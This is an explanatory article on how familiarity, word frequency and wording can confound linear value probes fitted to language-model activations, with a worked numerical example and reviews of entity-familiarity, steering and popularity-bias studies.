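# Familiarity, word frequency and wording as confounds in value probes for language models

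## Value probes and how a surface property enters them

A value probe is a small statistical model that takes a language model's internal state as input and predicts which of several options the language model or a person prefers. The preferences come from choices a researcher has recorded from the language model, or from a person who compared two pieces of text. Value probes come from interpretability research, the study of what neural networks compute internally. They are useful because developers train language models to give acceptable answers, so what a model writes about its own values is weak evidence of how it ranks outcomes when it has to choose. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) argue that the danger from an AI system depends on its goals and values as well as its capabilities, and that people may need to inspect and control those values as carefully as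 they manage capabilities.

A probe learns from examples that differ in more than one way. The options a model prefers may also have better-known names, more common words or shorter descriptions. A probe fitted to such examples can predict preferences well by using one of these properties instead of detecting preference itself. This error is most harmful when someone uses the probe to compare a model before and after further training. New training text makes names and phrases more familiar to the model whether or not it changes what the model prefers, so the probe may show a change in values that didn't happen.

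### Activations, linear probes and utilities

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every layer, it computes a vector for each token, called the token's activation at that layer. In most of the models that researchers probe, this vector is a list of several thousand numbers. Each token's activation draws on the tokens before it, so the activation at the end of a sentence can carry information about the whole sentence, such as its subject, its grammar, its length and the people it names. Training, rather than a person, determines what the individual numbers encode, so researchers have to find this out afterwards.

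A linear probe is the simplest tool for finding out. It multiplies each number in the activation x by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant:

score = w · x + b

The weights w define a direction in activation space, and the score measures how far an activation lies along it. Researchers keep the probe this simple because a large network on top of the activations could compute the answer itself, whereas a weighted sum can only detect what already lies along some direction. Many properties do lie along a direction. *Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026) gives as examples whether a sentence is about France and whether a model is about to refuse a request, and adds valence, which is how pleasant or unpleasant a piece of text is.

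To fit a value probe, a researcher also needs a number that stands for preference. Decision theory uses utilities, which are numbers assigned to options so that the preferred option has the higher number. For a finite set of options, utilities exist if the preferences are complete (any two options are ranked or tied) and transitive (anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C). Language models nearly meet these conditions. Mazeika and colleagues sampled triples of options and found that circular preferences fell below 1% for the largest models they tested. Utilities can still be fitted to slightly inconsistent choices, because the usual method treats each choice as noisy.

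### From choices to a fitted probe

Mazeika and colleagues assembled 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world. Some concern the model ("You receive a kayak"), and others concern politics, science or catastrophe. They showed a model two descriptions at a time, labelled A and B, asked which state it would prefer, and allowed only the letter as an answer. They asked about each pair 20 times, ten times in each order, so that a habit of answering "A" averages out to indifference. The share of answers favouring an option estimates the probability that the model picks it.

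With 500 options there are 124,750 possible pairs. The researchers queried 8,965 of them. They started with a random set, then favoured pairs whose options had similar fitted utilities and had appeared in few comparisons, because querying those pairs resolves the most uncertainty.

The next step turns choices into numbers. In a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, the value of an option varies a little from one occasion to the next. Option A has a utility drawn from a normal distribution with mean μA and variance σA², option B likewise, and the chooser takes whichever draw is higher. The difference between two independent normal draws is itself normal, with mean μA − μB and variance σA² + σB². The probability that A wins is therefore

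P(A over B) = Φ((μA − μB) / √(σA² + σB²)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If every option is equally noisy, one can choose the unit of measurement so that the square root equals 1, and the formula shortens to

P(A over B) = Φ(μA − μB).

Equal means give a probability of one half, a difference of 1 gives 84%, and a difference of 2 gives 98%. Mazeika and colleagues fitted the longer version, which has a mean and a variance for each of the 500 outcomes, or 1,000 parameters in total.

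The main alternative is the Bradley-Terry model, which replaces the normal curve by the logistic one:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(uA − uB))).

In this model, the difference in utility equals the logarithm of the odds. A difference of 1 gives a 73% probability of choosing the option with higher utility, and a difference of about 1.7 is needed to match the 84% from the Thurstonian formula, so utilities from the two models can't be compared without rescaling. The choice of model usually matters little for ranking the options. Both models use only differences in utility, so adding 10 to every utility changes none of the probabilities, and a utility of zero has no special meaning.

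The fitted utilities are those that best account for the recorded choices, and they are tested by predicting choices on pairs left out of the fit. For GPT-4o, they predicted 92.0% of held-out preferences. Mazeika and colleagues ran the same procedure on a simulated chooser that answered at random and obtained 50.3%, which shows that the procedure does not produce an order where there is none.

Only now do the activations come in. The researcher feeds each option to the model, records the activation at a chosen layer and token, and fits a probe that predicts the option's utility. One common method is ridge regression. It looks for the weights that minimise

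Σ (μi − w · xi − b)² + α‖w‖²,

the squared error over all options plus a penalty on large weights. Without the penalty the fit would be worthless: with 500 options and several thousand coordinates, a regression can reproduce any set of labels exactly, including random ones. (Control tasks, which give a probe arbitrary labels to learn, measure this capacity.) Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, fitted ridge probes of this kind to utilities for tasks that Gemma-3-27B chose between.

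Another route skips the separate utilities. If the utility of an option is itself a weighted sum of its activation, u = w · x, the Bradley-Terry formula becomes

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w · (xA − xB))),

which is logistic regression on the difference between two activations. Mazeika and colleagues did something similar with the Thurstonian formula, letting linear probes supply the mean and the variance for each outcome and training them on the same recorded choices.

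Mazeika and colleagues tested three Llama models, with 1, 8 and 70 billion parameters, and picked the best layer of each. The probe's accuracy stayed near chance in the smaller models, but in larger ones it approached that of the utilities fitted directly to the choices. Error also fell with depth in the network. They conclude that representations of utility exist in the hidden states of large models. The evidence fits that conclusion, but the probe would also improve with scale if it used only other properties of the description, because larger models encode more of everything about it, including what it refers to and how well known that is. The directly fitted utilities show how well any probe could do on these data, but not which property of the description a successful probe has picked up.

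### Whose preference the labels record

The labels in the method just described come from the model's own choices, so they are the most direct evidence of what it prefers. The kind of preference they measure depends on the options. If the options are descriptions of outcomes, the model gives an opinion about states of the world that its answer won't bring about, and Mazeika and colleagues class their own data as stated preferences. The label is closer to behaviour when the options are tasks and the model goes on to carry out the one it picks.

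Outcome descriptions are also ambiguous, which Mazeika and colleagues note as a limitation of their study. Each description is news relative to an assumed state of the world, which the prompt does not specify. A model that already believes cancer has been cured may give little value to the news that it has. Two models with the same values can therefore assign different utilities to the same description because their beliefs differ. The same could happen to one model before and after further training.

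A second kind of training data consists of pairs of replies to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected. HH-RLHF, a widely used dataset from Anthropic, records which of two assistant replies a human rater picked. A probe trained on these labels predicts which reply the raters preferred. High accuracy means that the model's activations contain information about human preferences, but a model may represent those preferences accurately without sharing them.

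Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) trained such a probe in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, using pairs of replies from UltraFeedback, a dataset of rated replies. For each pair, they subtracted the activation at the final token of the rejected reply from the activation at the final token of the chosen one. They labelled this difference 1 and its negative 0, then fitted a logistic regression at every layer. The symmetric design keeps the probe from relying on the absolute size of the activations, but it does not remove a property that differs consistently within the pairs. If raters tended to choose the longer reply, for example, the difference vectors would consistently contain the difference in length. It is also easy to lose track of whose preferences a probe measures. UltraFeedback's ratings come from a language model acting as a judge, so a probe trained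 on them predicts that judge's preferences.

The third kind uses single words and word pairs. In *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, Lu, Song and Wang (2025) compiled 100 pairs, 80 with a positive and a negative member, such as "correct" and "incorrect", and 20 neutral, such as "banana" and "apple". They asked Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to classify 80 valenced words as positive or negative and took the first principal component of the activations, which is the direction along which they varied most. The calculation uses no labels, so this direction is not a fitted probe, but researchers use such directions in the same way. The model is judging a word's connotation here, and it can classify "vacation" as positive even if there is nothing it would choose.

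*From Monolingual to Bilingual* (2025) probed a model for the valence of words, using human labels based on English, while the prompt assigned the model the identity of a speaker of a particular language. Under the English identity, accuracy climbed from 0.48 in the first layer to above 0.99 from layer 30 onward. Under the Dutch identity, it levelled off at 0.74 and fell to 0.59 in the last layer. The study links the variation to language identity and lexical familiarity. This suggests that the accuracy of a value probe can depend on how familiar the words are to the model.

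Word pairs also have surface differences that are hard to avoid. "Incorrect" is longer than "correct", and many negative words in English consist of a positive word plus a prefix. Lu and colleagues found that axes derived from different tasks can also overlap. Scores on their main axis, which they derived from the model's support for or opposition to statements on social and political topics, correlated at 0.964 with scores on the word-valence axis and at 0.995 with scores on an axis derived from true and false statements about alphabetical order. They conclude that one dimension represents both "what is good" and "what is true". But the shared dimension could also be a direction for the coming affirmative answer, because in every one of these tasks they took the activation just before the model answered with a word like "positive" or "right", or with a letter that stood for support.

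### Confounds, and three claims that need separate evidence

A confound for a value probe is a property that varies with preference in the data and lets the probe succeed without reading preference. The same property can be a confound in one dataset and not in another. Length, for example, is a serious problem only when the descriptions of preferred and dispreferred options differ in length. *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (2026) describes a similar problem in an earlier study of emotion words, where valence and word frequency varied together, so it was unclear which of them explained the reported pattern.

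The outcome descriptions in *Utility Engineering* show how easily such links could arise. "You receive a kayak" has four words, while a sentence in the same set about a national carbon tax in the United States has thirteen. Some descriptions name Google or McDonald's, and others name no company or person. The descriptions were written to cover a wide range of subjects, and there is no reason to expect length, vocabulary and fame to be spread evenly across a model's likes and dislikes.

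Much confusion about probes comes from treating three claims as one. The first is that a property is decodable, meaning that some probe trained for the purpose recovers it from the activations of new items. The second is that a particular probe reads the property, meaning that its score changes when only the property changes. The third is that the model uses the property, meaning that its choices would change if its internal representation of the property changed.

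A probe can recover a property from a network even when that property isn't useful for the network's task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) showed this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, using older and smaller networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another. They built a version of the training data in which the main verb of every sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help a network choose between answers. They then trained probes to recover tense from the network's sentence vectors, on sentences where it did vary. The probes were right in 78% to 83% of cases, where guessing would have given 50%, and they did about as well on networks whose training data had contained all tenses. The tense information came partly from the word vectors that the networks started with. When Ravichander and colleagues replaced these with random ones, in networks trained on the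 full data, accuracy for tense dropped from 75–84% to 60–63%.

Modern language models learn from far more text and need to predict all of it, so length, rarity and familiarity should be decodable from their activations almost everywhere. That alone is not evidence against a value probe. The concern comes from the second claim, and high accuracy does not show whether that claim is true.

The third claim requires an intervention. In steering experiments, a researcher adds a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model runs and watches its output. When Lu and colleagues did this with their axis, the model's choices within valenced word pairs shifted strongly, while the effect on neutral pairs was too small to distinguish from zero. This is better evidence than accuracy, but it shows how the model behaves when steered, not necessarily what it relies on otherwise. A direction can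 also predict utilities accurately and have almost no effect on choices, as Gilg and colleagues found in a larger model, Qwen-3.5-122B.

A probe that detects familiarity does not measure preference, even if the model prefers some options because they are familiar and the probe has therefore found a real cause of the preference. Suppose an instruction makes the model dislike a famous person it used to favour. The person is still as famous as before, so a probe that detects fame will keep giving the same high score.

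### A worked example with two coordinates

The way a surface property gets into a probe is easiest to see in an artificial case with two coordinates instead of several thousand. Let y be +1 for options that the model prefers and −1 for those it does not, with equal numbers of each. The first coordinate encodes value, imperfectly:

v = y + ε,

where ε is normal noise with mean 0 and variance 1. The second encodes familiarity. It is f = +3 for familiar items and f = −3 for unfamiliar ones, with no noise at all. In the training data familiarity agrees with preference in 80% of the items. The remaining 20% consist of unfamiliar things that the model prefers and familiar things that it does not.

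A probe that used only the value coordinate would classify an item as preferred whenever v is above zero. For a preferred item v = 1 + ε, so the classification is correct when ε exceeds −1, which happens with probability Φ(1) = 84.1%. Familiarity alone would be correct in 80% of cases, so value is the better predictor.

Now fit both together with linear discriminant analysis, a standard method for separating two groups. When the coordinates do not vary together inside each group, which holds here, the method gives each coordinate a weight proportional to the distance between the two group means divided by the variance within a group. For value the means are +1 and −1, the distance is 2, the variance is 1, and the weight comes to 2. For familiarity the mean among preferred items is 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 3 = 1.8, and among the others −1.8, so the distance is 3.6. The square of f is always 9, which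 makes the variance within a group 9 − 1.8² = 5.76. The weight is 3.6 / 5.76 = 0.625. The probe's score is therefore

s = 2v + 0.625f,

and by symmetry the dividing line lies at zero.

Take a preferred item. Value contributes 2 + 2ε to the score, and familiarity contributes either +1.875 or −1.875. If the item is familiar the score is 3.875 + 2ε, which is positive when ε exceeds −1.9375, and the probe is right with probability 97.4%. If it is unfamiliar the score is 0.125 + 2ε, and the probability drops to 52.5%, hardly better than a coin toss. Dispreferred items mirror these figures. In the training mixture the accuracy is

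0.8 × 97.4% + 0.2 × 52.5% = 88.4%.

Compared with value alone, the probe gains about 13 points on four fifths of the items and loses about 32 points on the other fifth. The net gain is 4.3 points, so minimising error during fitting will produce this trade-off.

Using familiarity stops improving accuracy when the mixture of items changes. If familiarity agrees with preference in only half the items, accuracy is the average of 97.4% (when they agree) and 52.5% (when they disagree), or 74.9%. If the original proportions are reversed, so that familiarity agrees with preference in only 20% of items, accuracy is 61.5%. The value coordinate alone would have scored 84.1% with any of these mixtures.

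| Items where familiarity agrees with preference | Discriminant probe | Logistic probe | Value coordinate alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80%, as in training | 88.4% | 88.8% | 84.1% |
| 50% | 74.9% | 78.8% | 84.1% |
| 20% | 61.5% | 68.7% | 84.1% |

The logistic column shows that the fault occurs with more than one fitting method. With unlimited data, logistic regression would give value a weight of 2 and familiarity a weight of 0.462, which is ln(0.8/0.2) divided by 3. These weights are the best possible for the training mixture, yet familiarity still affects the score. A ridge penalty can increase familiarity's relative weight because it penalizes large weights, and familiarity, which ranges from −3 to +3, needs only a small weight to move the score. Without a penalty, the familiarity weight is 0.31 times the value weight. With a penalty of 1 per item, it is 0.53 times. Rescaling all coordinates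 to the same variance removes this advantage, but familiarity remains correlated with preference.

The discriminant weight on familiarity depends heavily on the strength of the link. At 55% agreement it would be only 0.07. At 95% it would be 3.2, larger than the weight on value, and the probe would follow familiarity almost regardless of the value coordinate.

This example supports two of the three claims from the previous section. Familiarity is perfectly decodable because its coordinate has no noise, and the probe reads it with a weight of 0.625. The example does not show whether the model uses familiarity, because every number above would be the same if the model's choices depended only on value and familiarity merely correlated with it.

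Suppose next that someone trains the model further on texts about an unfamiliar item that the model does not prefer. The item becomes familiar, so f moves from −3 to +3, and nothing else changes. The probe's score rises by 0.625 × 6 = 3.75. If the model instead came to prefer the item while familiarity stayed constant, v would rise by 2 on average and the score by 4, so the two changes have nearly the same effect on the score.

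Testing a probe on held-out items does not reveal this confound. Researchers split their items at random, fit the probe on one part and test it on the other, which detects overfitting, where a probe has learned accidents of the particular training items. But the link between familiarity and preference holds across the whole item set. A random split leaves it about equally strong in both parts, so familiarity agrees with preference in about 80% of the test items too, and the confounded probe scores 88.4% on them. A larger test set only makes that figure more precise. A researcher who chose between the two probes by held-out accuracy would discard the one that reads value alone, which scores 84.1%, and keep the confounded one.

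The test results still contain the information needed to find the fault. In a test set of 500 items, the preferred option would be the more familiar one in about 400 and the less familiar one in about 100. The probe would get 97% of the first group right and 52% or 53% of the second, a gap far too wide to be chance. But researchers would see this gap only if they measured each item's familiarity and split the results by it. Holding out whole topics instead of random items is a stricter test, and it helps when the link between familiarity and preference differs between topics. If the model tends to prefer the more familiar option in every topic, the held-out topic has the same link and the probe still passes.

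## Familiar names and unfamiliar ones

To split a probe's results by familiarity, a researcher needs to measure how much the model has learned about each named entity. Familiarity is a property of the entity (the person, place, company or product), not of the words in its name. "Wilson Brown" consists of two common words, but a model has learned nothing about a basketball player called Wilson Brown, because there is no such player. Language models have an internal signal that distinguishes familiar entities from unfamiliar ones, and a value probe can pick it up.

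### How a model marks a name as known

Much of the later work builds on an experiment from 2024. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, asked Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and they dropped the cases in between. They then examined the activation at the last token of each name with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction, or latent, is active on some inputs and zero on others, so they could score it by

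separation = share of known names on which it is active − share of unknown names on which it is active.

To find latents that work for every type of entity, the researchers scored each latent on all four types and kept the one whose lowest score was highest. The latent chosen for known names is active on "Michael Jordan", and the one for unknown names is active on the misspelling "Michael Joordan". The latents that best separated known from unknown names were in the middle layers.

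Steering showed that these directions affect behaviour. When the researchers added the unknown-name direction to the activations of the 2-billion-parameter chat model, it refused almost every question, even one about a famous player. Adding the known-name direction made it invent facts about Wilson Brown. The autoencoders came from the base model, before any chat training, so the signal does not depend on training the model to refuse. The signal is also a single direction that works for players, songs and cities, so a linear probe can find it easily.

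### Four ways to measure familiarity

Quizzing the model, as Ferrando and colleagues did, works only for entities with facts to check. Wikipedia page views are easier to collect and the same for every model, but they measure the public's interest in a subject, not what a particular model was trained on.

Where developers have published the training text, counting names in it is a more direct measure. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, indexed the 7.4 trillion tokens used to train OLMo, an open family of models, and counted how often each entity's name and aliases occurred. For each of five types of entity, they kept the 200 rarest and the 200 most frequent in their sample. The rank correlation between counts and page views (1 for identical order, 0 for no relation) averaged 0.76 over the whole set, but 0.41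 among the frequent entities and 0.10 among the rare ones. The overall figure is higher partly because the set includes only the extremes. Page views are therefore useful for separating famous names from obscure ones, but of little use for ranking the obscure ones.

A third measure comes from the model itself. It is the average log-probability that the model gives to the tokens of the name:

Fam(e) = (1/L) Σ log P(token ℓ | earlier tokens of the name),

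where L is the number of tokens. Suppose a famous surname follows its first name with probability 0.9, and the first name alone has probability 0.001. The mean is (−6.91 − 0.11)/2 = −3.5. If the surname had probability 0.002, as it might for a stranger, the mean would be −6.6. Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, computed this score for 22 models and found rank correlations with page views between 0.51 and 0.85, with a mean of 0.70. The score needs no outside data, and a researcher can recompute it after further training. However, it also rises when the name's words are common, so Wilson Brown would score too well.

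Invented names provide a baseline of zero familiarity, since the model can't have learned anything about a person who does not exist. But an invented name may be an odd string, and a probe might respond to that instead. Two studies of Polish names address this problem.

### Famous, obscure and invented names in Polish

In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Brzezinka (2026) tested four sizes of Bielik, a Polish model family, on athletes, cities, writers and musicians. Each category had 42 famous, 42 real but obscure and 42 invented entities. The prompt asked in Polish who or what the entity was, and Brzezinka took the measurement at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything.

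One readout was a linear probe. The other needed no labels and measured how concentrated the activity in a layer was. If aᵢ is the activation of neuron i and pᵢ = aᵢ²/Σaⱼ² is its share of the total, then Σpᵢ² equals 1 when a single neuron does everything and 0.001 when a thousand neurons share the work equally. Brzezinka used this quantity and the entropy of the same shares, and reported the better of the two. The results are AUROC values. AUROC is the probability that a random member of one group scores higher than a random member of the other, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. For athletes, the four models gave these ranges:

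| Contrast | Concentration of activity | Linear probe | Number of tokens in the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous and invented | 0.95–0.98 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.61–0.68 |
| Famous and obscure but real | 0.97–1.00 | 1.00 | 0.52–0.69 |
| Obscure but real and invented | 0.70–0.82 | 0.82–0.91 | 0.52–0.64 |

The middle row matters most because every name in it belongs to a real person, so strange strings cannot explain the separation of 0.97 to 1.00. The bottom row compares two groups that should be equally unfamiliar to the model, yet the activations still distinguish them to some extent. Some of the signal in a comparison with invented names therefore comes from the form of the name, although a few of the obscure athletes may also have appeared in the models' training data.

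The probe detects something closer to prior exposure to a name than to detailed knowledge of the person. Under the strictest grading, the largest model gave five correct answers out of five for 19 of the 42 famous athletes, and the smallest did so for none. The smallest model's activations still separated famous names from invented ones nearly perfectly.

### Degrees of familiarity, and refusals

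Comparing famous names with invented ones cannot show whether the signal varies by degree. For a second study in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, Brzezinka (2026) assembled 1,200 real Polish entities in ten equal bands of Wikipedia page views, plus 240 invented ones, and tested twelve models. Brzezinka trained the probe to separate the top three bands from the invented names, then checked whether its score rose with page views among the real ones.

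In the seven models with extensive Polish training, the probe tended to score better-known names higher, with average rank correlations from 0.28 to 0.57. In Gemma-4 and Qwen3 the correlation was never above 0.11, although the probe still distinguished real names from invented ones. Size did not explain the difference, since Qwen3 stayed near zero from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. For two of the Polish models, the version before additional Polish training was also published. The correlation rose from 0.10 to 0.28 with that training in one and from 0.19 to 0.36 in the other. Familiarity is therefore graded in models trained on a lot of text about the entities in question, and closer to a yes-or-no signal in other models. Dropping all unknown names from a dataset does not necessarily remove the confound, because the better-known of two known names can still score higher.

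The form of the name was again a partial explanation. A classifier that used only the letters of the name distinguished real from invented names with an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.86 to 0.93 for the probes on the largest model of each family.

Whether familiarity affects a model's behavior depends on the model. Of those four largest models, only Gemma-4-12B ever refused to answer, in 533 of 1,200 responses about real entities. The other three never refused in 1,600 responses each. The earlier Bielik study found two refusals in 2,520 responses. Gemma-4 refused mostly when asked about people and rarely when asked about cities, so its refusals seem to reflect both the familiarity signal and extra caution about biographies.

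Brzezinka then took the difference between Gemma-4-12B's average activations for known and unfamiliar athletes and steered the model along it. Steering towards "unfamiliar" raised refusals for known athletes from 24% to 100%, and steering towards "familiar" lowered refusals for unfamiliar athletes from 73% to zero. Brzezinka found and tested the direction on the same 42 athletes per group, and steered throughout the answer. The results show that the direction can control refusals in this model, but not that the model's ordinary refusals depend on it.

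### Do models choose the more familiar option?

Abdallah and colleagues wrote several multiple-choice versions of each of 12,210 factual questions. The versions differed only in the popularity of the three wrong options, measured by Wikipedia page views. In the hardest version, every wrong option was more popular than the right one.

Their headline results need care because every wrong option in this version was more popular than the right answer. On questions that five of the models had already answered correctly without options, 99.8% of the errors went to a more popular option, but this design would produce a figure close to 100% for any model that makes mistakes. It also largely explains a correlation of −0.86 between being right and the popularity of the chosen option, averaged over 22 models on one of the four question sets.

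Accuracy is a fairer test, and the results are mixed. Llama-3-8B was right 45.5% of the time when the wrong options were all more popular and 44.9% when they were all less popular. For some questions the researchers could not find less popular options and used random ones, which weakens this comparison. Accuracy differed more for stronger models, falling from 67.3% to 58.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 64.6% to 55.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

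When models answer incorrectly, they are also moderately more likely to pick popular names. DeepSeek-V2-Lite was wrong on 69% of the questions in the hardest version. It chose one of the two most popular options on 66% of questions, compared with the 46% expected if its errors had been spread evenly. In another version, the right answer was "None of the above", and the other options were one famous name and two obscure ones. Models chose the famous name 34% of the time and the right answer 11%, which leaves about 27% for each obscure name.

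Product recommendations come closer to preference than these choices, which record what a model believes to be true. Chu and Hou (2026), in *Incumbent Advantage*, offered three commercial models ten skincare products, one from a real brand and nine from invented ones, with the same rating, price, reviews and ingredients. The models recommended the real brand in all 670 valid trials, while a chooser with no brand bias would have done so in about 67. However, the familiar name worked as a tiebreaker between otherwise equal products. The researchers estimated that a rating 0.075 stars higher was enough for an invented brand to win half the time. Across their experiments on what drives the rankings, the brand accounted for 1.2% of the variation, and rating, price and reviews for 82.4%.

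When models recommend brands without a list to choose from, familiarity can matter even less. *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations* (2026) found "very limited evidence" of popularity bias in six models, which often left out large, established brands. Further questions showed that a low recommendation rate did not necessarily mean the model knew little about the brand. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025), however, found that reward models, which score answers during training, tend to score frequent words higher.

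### A probe for charities

Mozafari and colleagues also asked OLMo which of two entities was more popular and turned the answers into scores with the Bradley-Terry model. The scores followed the entities' counts in the training data, with a rank correlation of 0.74 in the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.80 in the 32-billion one. These scores reflect judgments of popularity, but the same procedure produces utilities when the questions ask about preferences. A probe fitted to the popularity scores would be a popularity probe, and if a model's preferences rank the items in nearly the same order, a value probe can be nearly identical to it.

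An invented set of six charities shows how this could happen. The utilities come from the model's choices about where to send a donation.

| Charity | Wikipedia page views per year | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Medical relief | 500,000 | 1.4 |
| Children's fund | 200,000 | 0.9 |
| Animal rescue | 90,000 | 0.1 |
| Village wells | 900 | 0.4 |
| Local museum | 400 | −1.0 |
| Lighthouse society | 150 | −1.8 |

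The more famous charity is preferred in 14 of the 15 pairs. The exception is village wells and animal rescue. The charities do different kinds of work, so a probe has to combine many features to predict utility from that work, whereas familiarity is a single direction that they all share. Six items are far too few to fit a probe, but with several hundred that follow the same pattern, regression would give the familiarity direction a large weight.

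Suppose the prompt now adds that the directors of the medical relief charity stole the donations, and the model ranks the charity last. A probe that tracks fame still ranks it first and gets all five comparisons involving the charity wrong. It is still right on nine of the other ten pairs, so its overall accuracy is 60%, which does not show that it missed the only preference that changed.

### When familiarity is a reason for the choice

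The example doesn't show why the model favoured famous charities. Good charities may become famous, and the model may prefer them because they are good. The model may also have read more about famous charities and so recall more in their favour. Or familiarity alone may lead the model to choose them, as in the mere-exposure effect, where people come to like things they have encountered often. In that last case, familiarity is part of the reason for the preference, so calling it a confound seems odd.

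Controlling for familiarity is harmless only when familiarity does not cause the choice. Suppose that utility is u = q + 0.5f, where f is familiarity, q is everything else the model cares about, and the two are independent with variance 1. The variance of u is 1 + 0.25 = 1.25, so familiarity accounts for 20% of it. A researcher who removes familiarity from the probe to be safe also removes a fifth of the variance in the model's real preferences.

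Even if familiarity does cause the choice, a probe that reads only familiarity is still not a value probe, as the case of the stolen donations shows. Whether familiarity causes the choices and whether the probe follows them when they change are separate questions, and they need different experiments:

| What the researcher changes | Choices, if familiarity causes them | Choices, if familiarity only accompanies them | A probe that reads familiarity |
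|---|---|---|---|
| How often the model has met the name, with nothing said for or against it | Shift | Stay the same | Score rises |
| The familiarity direction, by steering | Shift | Stay the same | Score rises |
| The preference, by an instruction, with the name unchanged | Shift | Shift | Score stays the same |

Repetition experiments come close to the top row. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) compared models' ratings of repeated and unseen statements in simulated social media. Repetition raised Qwen2.5-7B's ratings on every attribute, including truth by about one point, which suggests a general effect of familiarity. GPT-5-nano's truth ratings did not change significantly. Llama-3.1-8B rated repeated statements slightly truer but lower on other attributes. So familiarity can affect a model's evaluations, and the effect differs between models, even in direction. Chu and Hou's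 experiment cannot isolate this effect, because a real skincare brand differs from an invented one both in how often its name appears in the training data and in what information the data contains about its products.

For the middle row, the steering experiments described above measured refusals and invented answers, but neither Ferrando and colleagues nor Brzezinka tested whether moving an option along the familiarity direction makes a model choose it more often.

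A study of brands offers something like the bottom row. *How Language Models Learn Taste* (Parikh, 2026) asked 102 models to name a brand in each of 42 categories, and separately to recommend some and pick one. The most common brand named differed from the most common pick in 26 categories. For running shoes, models usually named Nike but picked Brooks, and for browsers they named Chrome but picked Firefox. The brand a model names first is often different from the one it picks, even though its training is the same in both cases.

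Parikh then followed three open models through training. The shift towards the picked brand came mainly with direct preference optimization, in which a model learns from pairs of answers which one is better. When the models chose from a fixed list, this stage raised the picked brand's share against the named brand by 11, 16 and 24 percentage points. When the smaller OLMo model wrote its answers freely, the change appeared at a later stage. A search of the 260,000 pairs used for OLMo 3 found only three cases where the better answer to a request for advice named the picked brand. The preference therefore shifted while exposure to the names barely changed, although indirect associations in the data may have contributed. Parikh measured answers and their probabilities, not activations, but the published checkpoints would suit a test of value probes. After direct preference optimization, a probe's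 score for Firefox should rise relative to its score for Chrome if the probe reads preference, and should hardly change if it reads familiarity.

Together, the experiments suggest that familiarity affects the model's choices, but usually weakly, and that it matters most when the options are otherwise alike. The options in preference datasets usually differ a great deal in substance, so familiarity probably explains little of why the model chooses as it does. It can still correlate with the choices strongly enough to confound a probe.

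### Context moves well-known names less

The test with an instruction has a complication of its own, because the same sentence may not affect all items equally. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, measured how far a statement placed before a question changes a model's answer. They defined an entity's susceptibility as

χ = H(A) − H(A | C),

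where H(A) is the uncertainty about the answer when the context is unknown and H(A | C) is the average uncertainty once it is known. If the contexts never affect the answer, χ is 0. If half of them make a model certain of "yes" and the other half certain of "no", χ is ln 2, or 0.69.

The researchers used 122 kinds of factual question, each with 50 real entities, 50 invented ones and 600 contexts. In a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters, real entities were significantly less susceptible than invented ones for 73 of the 122 open questions and 61 of the 122 yes-or-no questions. Susceptibility also fell as the entity and the answer appeared together more often in the training text, but the rank correlation was only −0.23. Little-known entities could have high or low susceptibility, while very well-known ones seldom had high susceptibility. The difference between real and invented entities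 generally grew with model size.

These were questions of fact, and preferences may behave differently. Still, a researcher who compares how far a probe's predictions move across items should allow for the effect. Suppose a warning lowers the utility of an obscure charity by 1.5 and that of a famous one by 0.5, and the probe's predictions fall by 1.2 and 0.4. The probe followed 80% of the change in both cases, but a researcher who looked only at the size of its movement would conclude that it works three times as well on the obscure charity. The researcher needs to compare the probe's predictions with the model's new choices for each item. If the choices for an item did not change, that item cannot show whether the probe would have followed a change.

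## Word frequency and text likelihood

The average log-probability of a name is an imperfect measure of familiarity, partly because it rises when the words in the name are common. Word frequency can confound a value probe even when the options contain no names. Some words appear billions of times in a model's training data, and others only a few hundred times.

### Token frequency, phrase frequency and likelihood

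Researchers use "common" for three quantities. Token frequency is how often one token occurs in a body of text, and phrase frequency is how often a sequence of tokens occurs. Text likelihood is the probability a model assigns to a piece of text in a particular context.

"Salt and pepper" and "pepper and salt" contain the same words, so a measure based on token frequency can't distinguish them. Their phrase frequencies differ because English speakers usually put salt first. Their likelihoods differ too, and also depend on the text before them. A language model predicts one token at a time, so the log-likelihood of a text x after a context u is a sum over its tokens:

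s(x | u) = Σ log P(token t | u and the earlier tokens of x).

Suppose that after "Season with" a model gives "salt" a probability of 0.3, then "and" 0.6 and "pepper" 0.9. The probability of "salt and pepper" is the product, 0.162, and its natural logarithm is −1.82. If the tokens in "pepper and salt" get 0.05, 0.4 and 0.7, the product is 0.014 and the logarithm is −4.27. In a recipe that has already used "pepper and salt", that order might be the more likely one, although neither word's overall frequency has changed.

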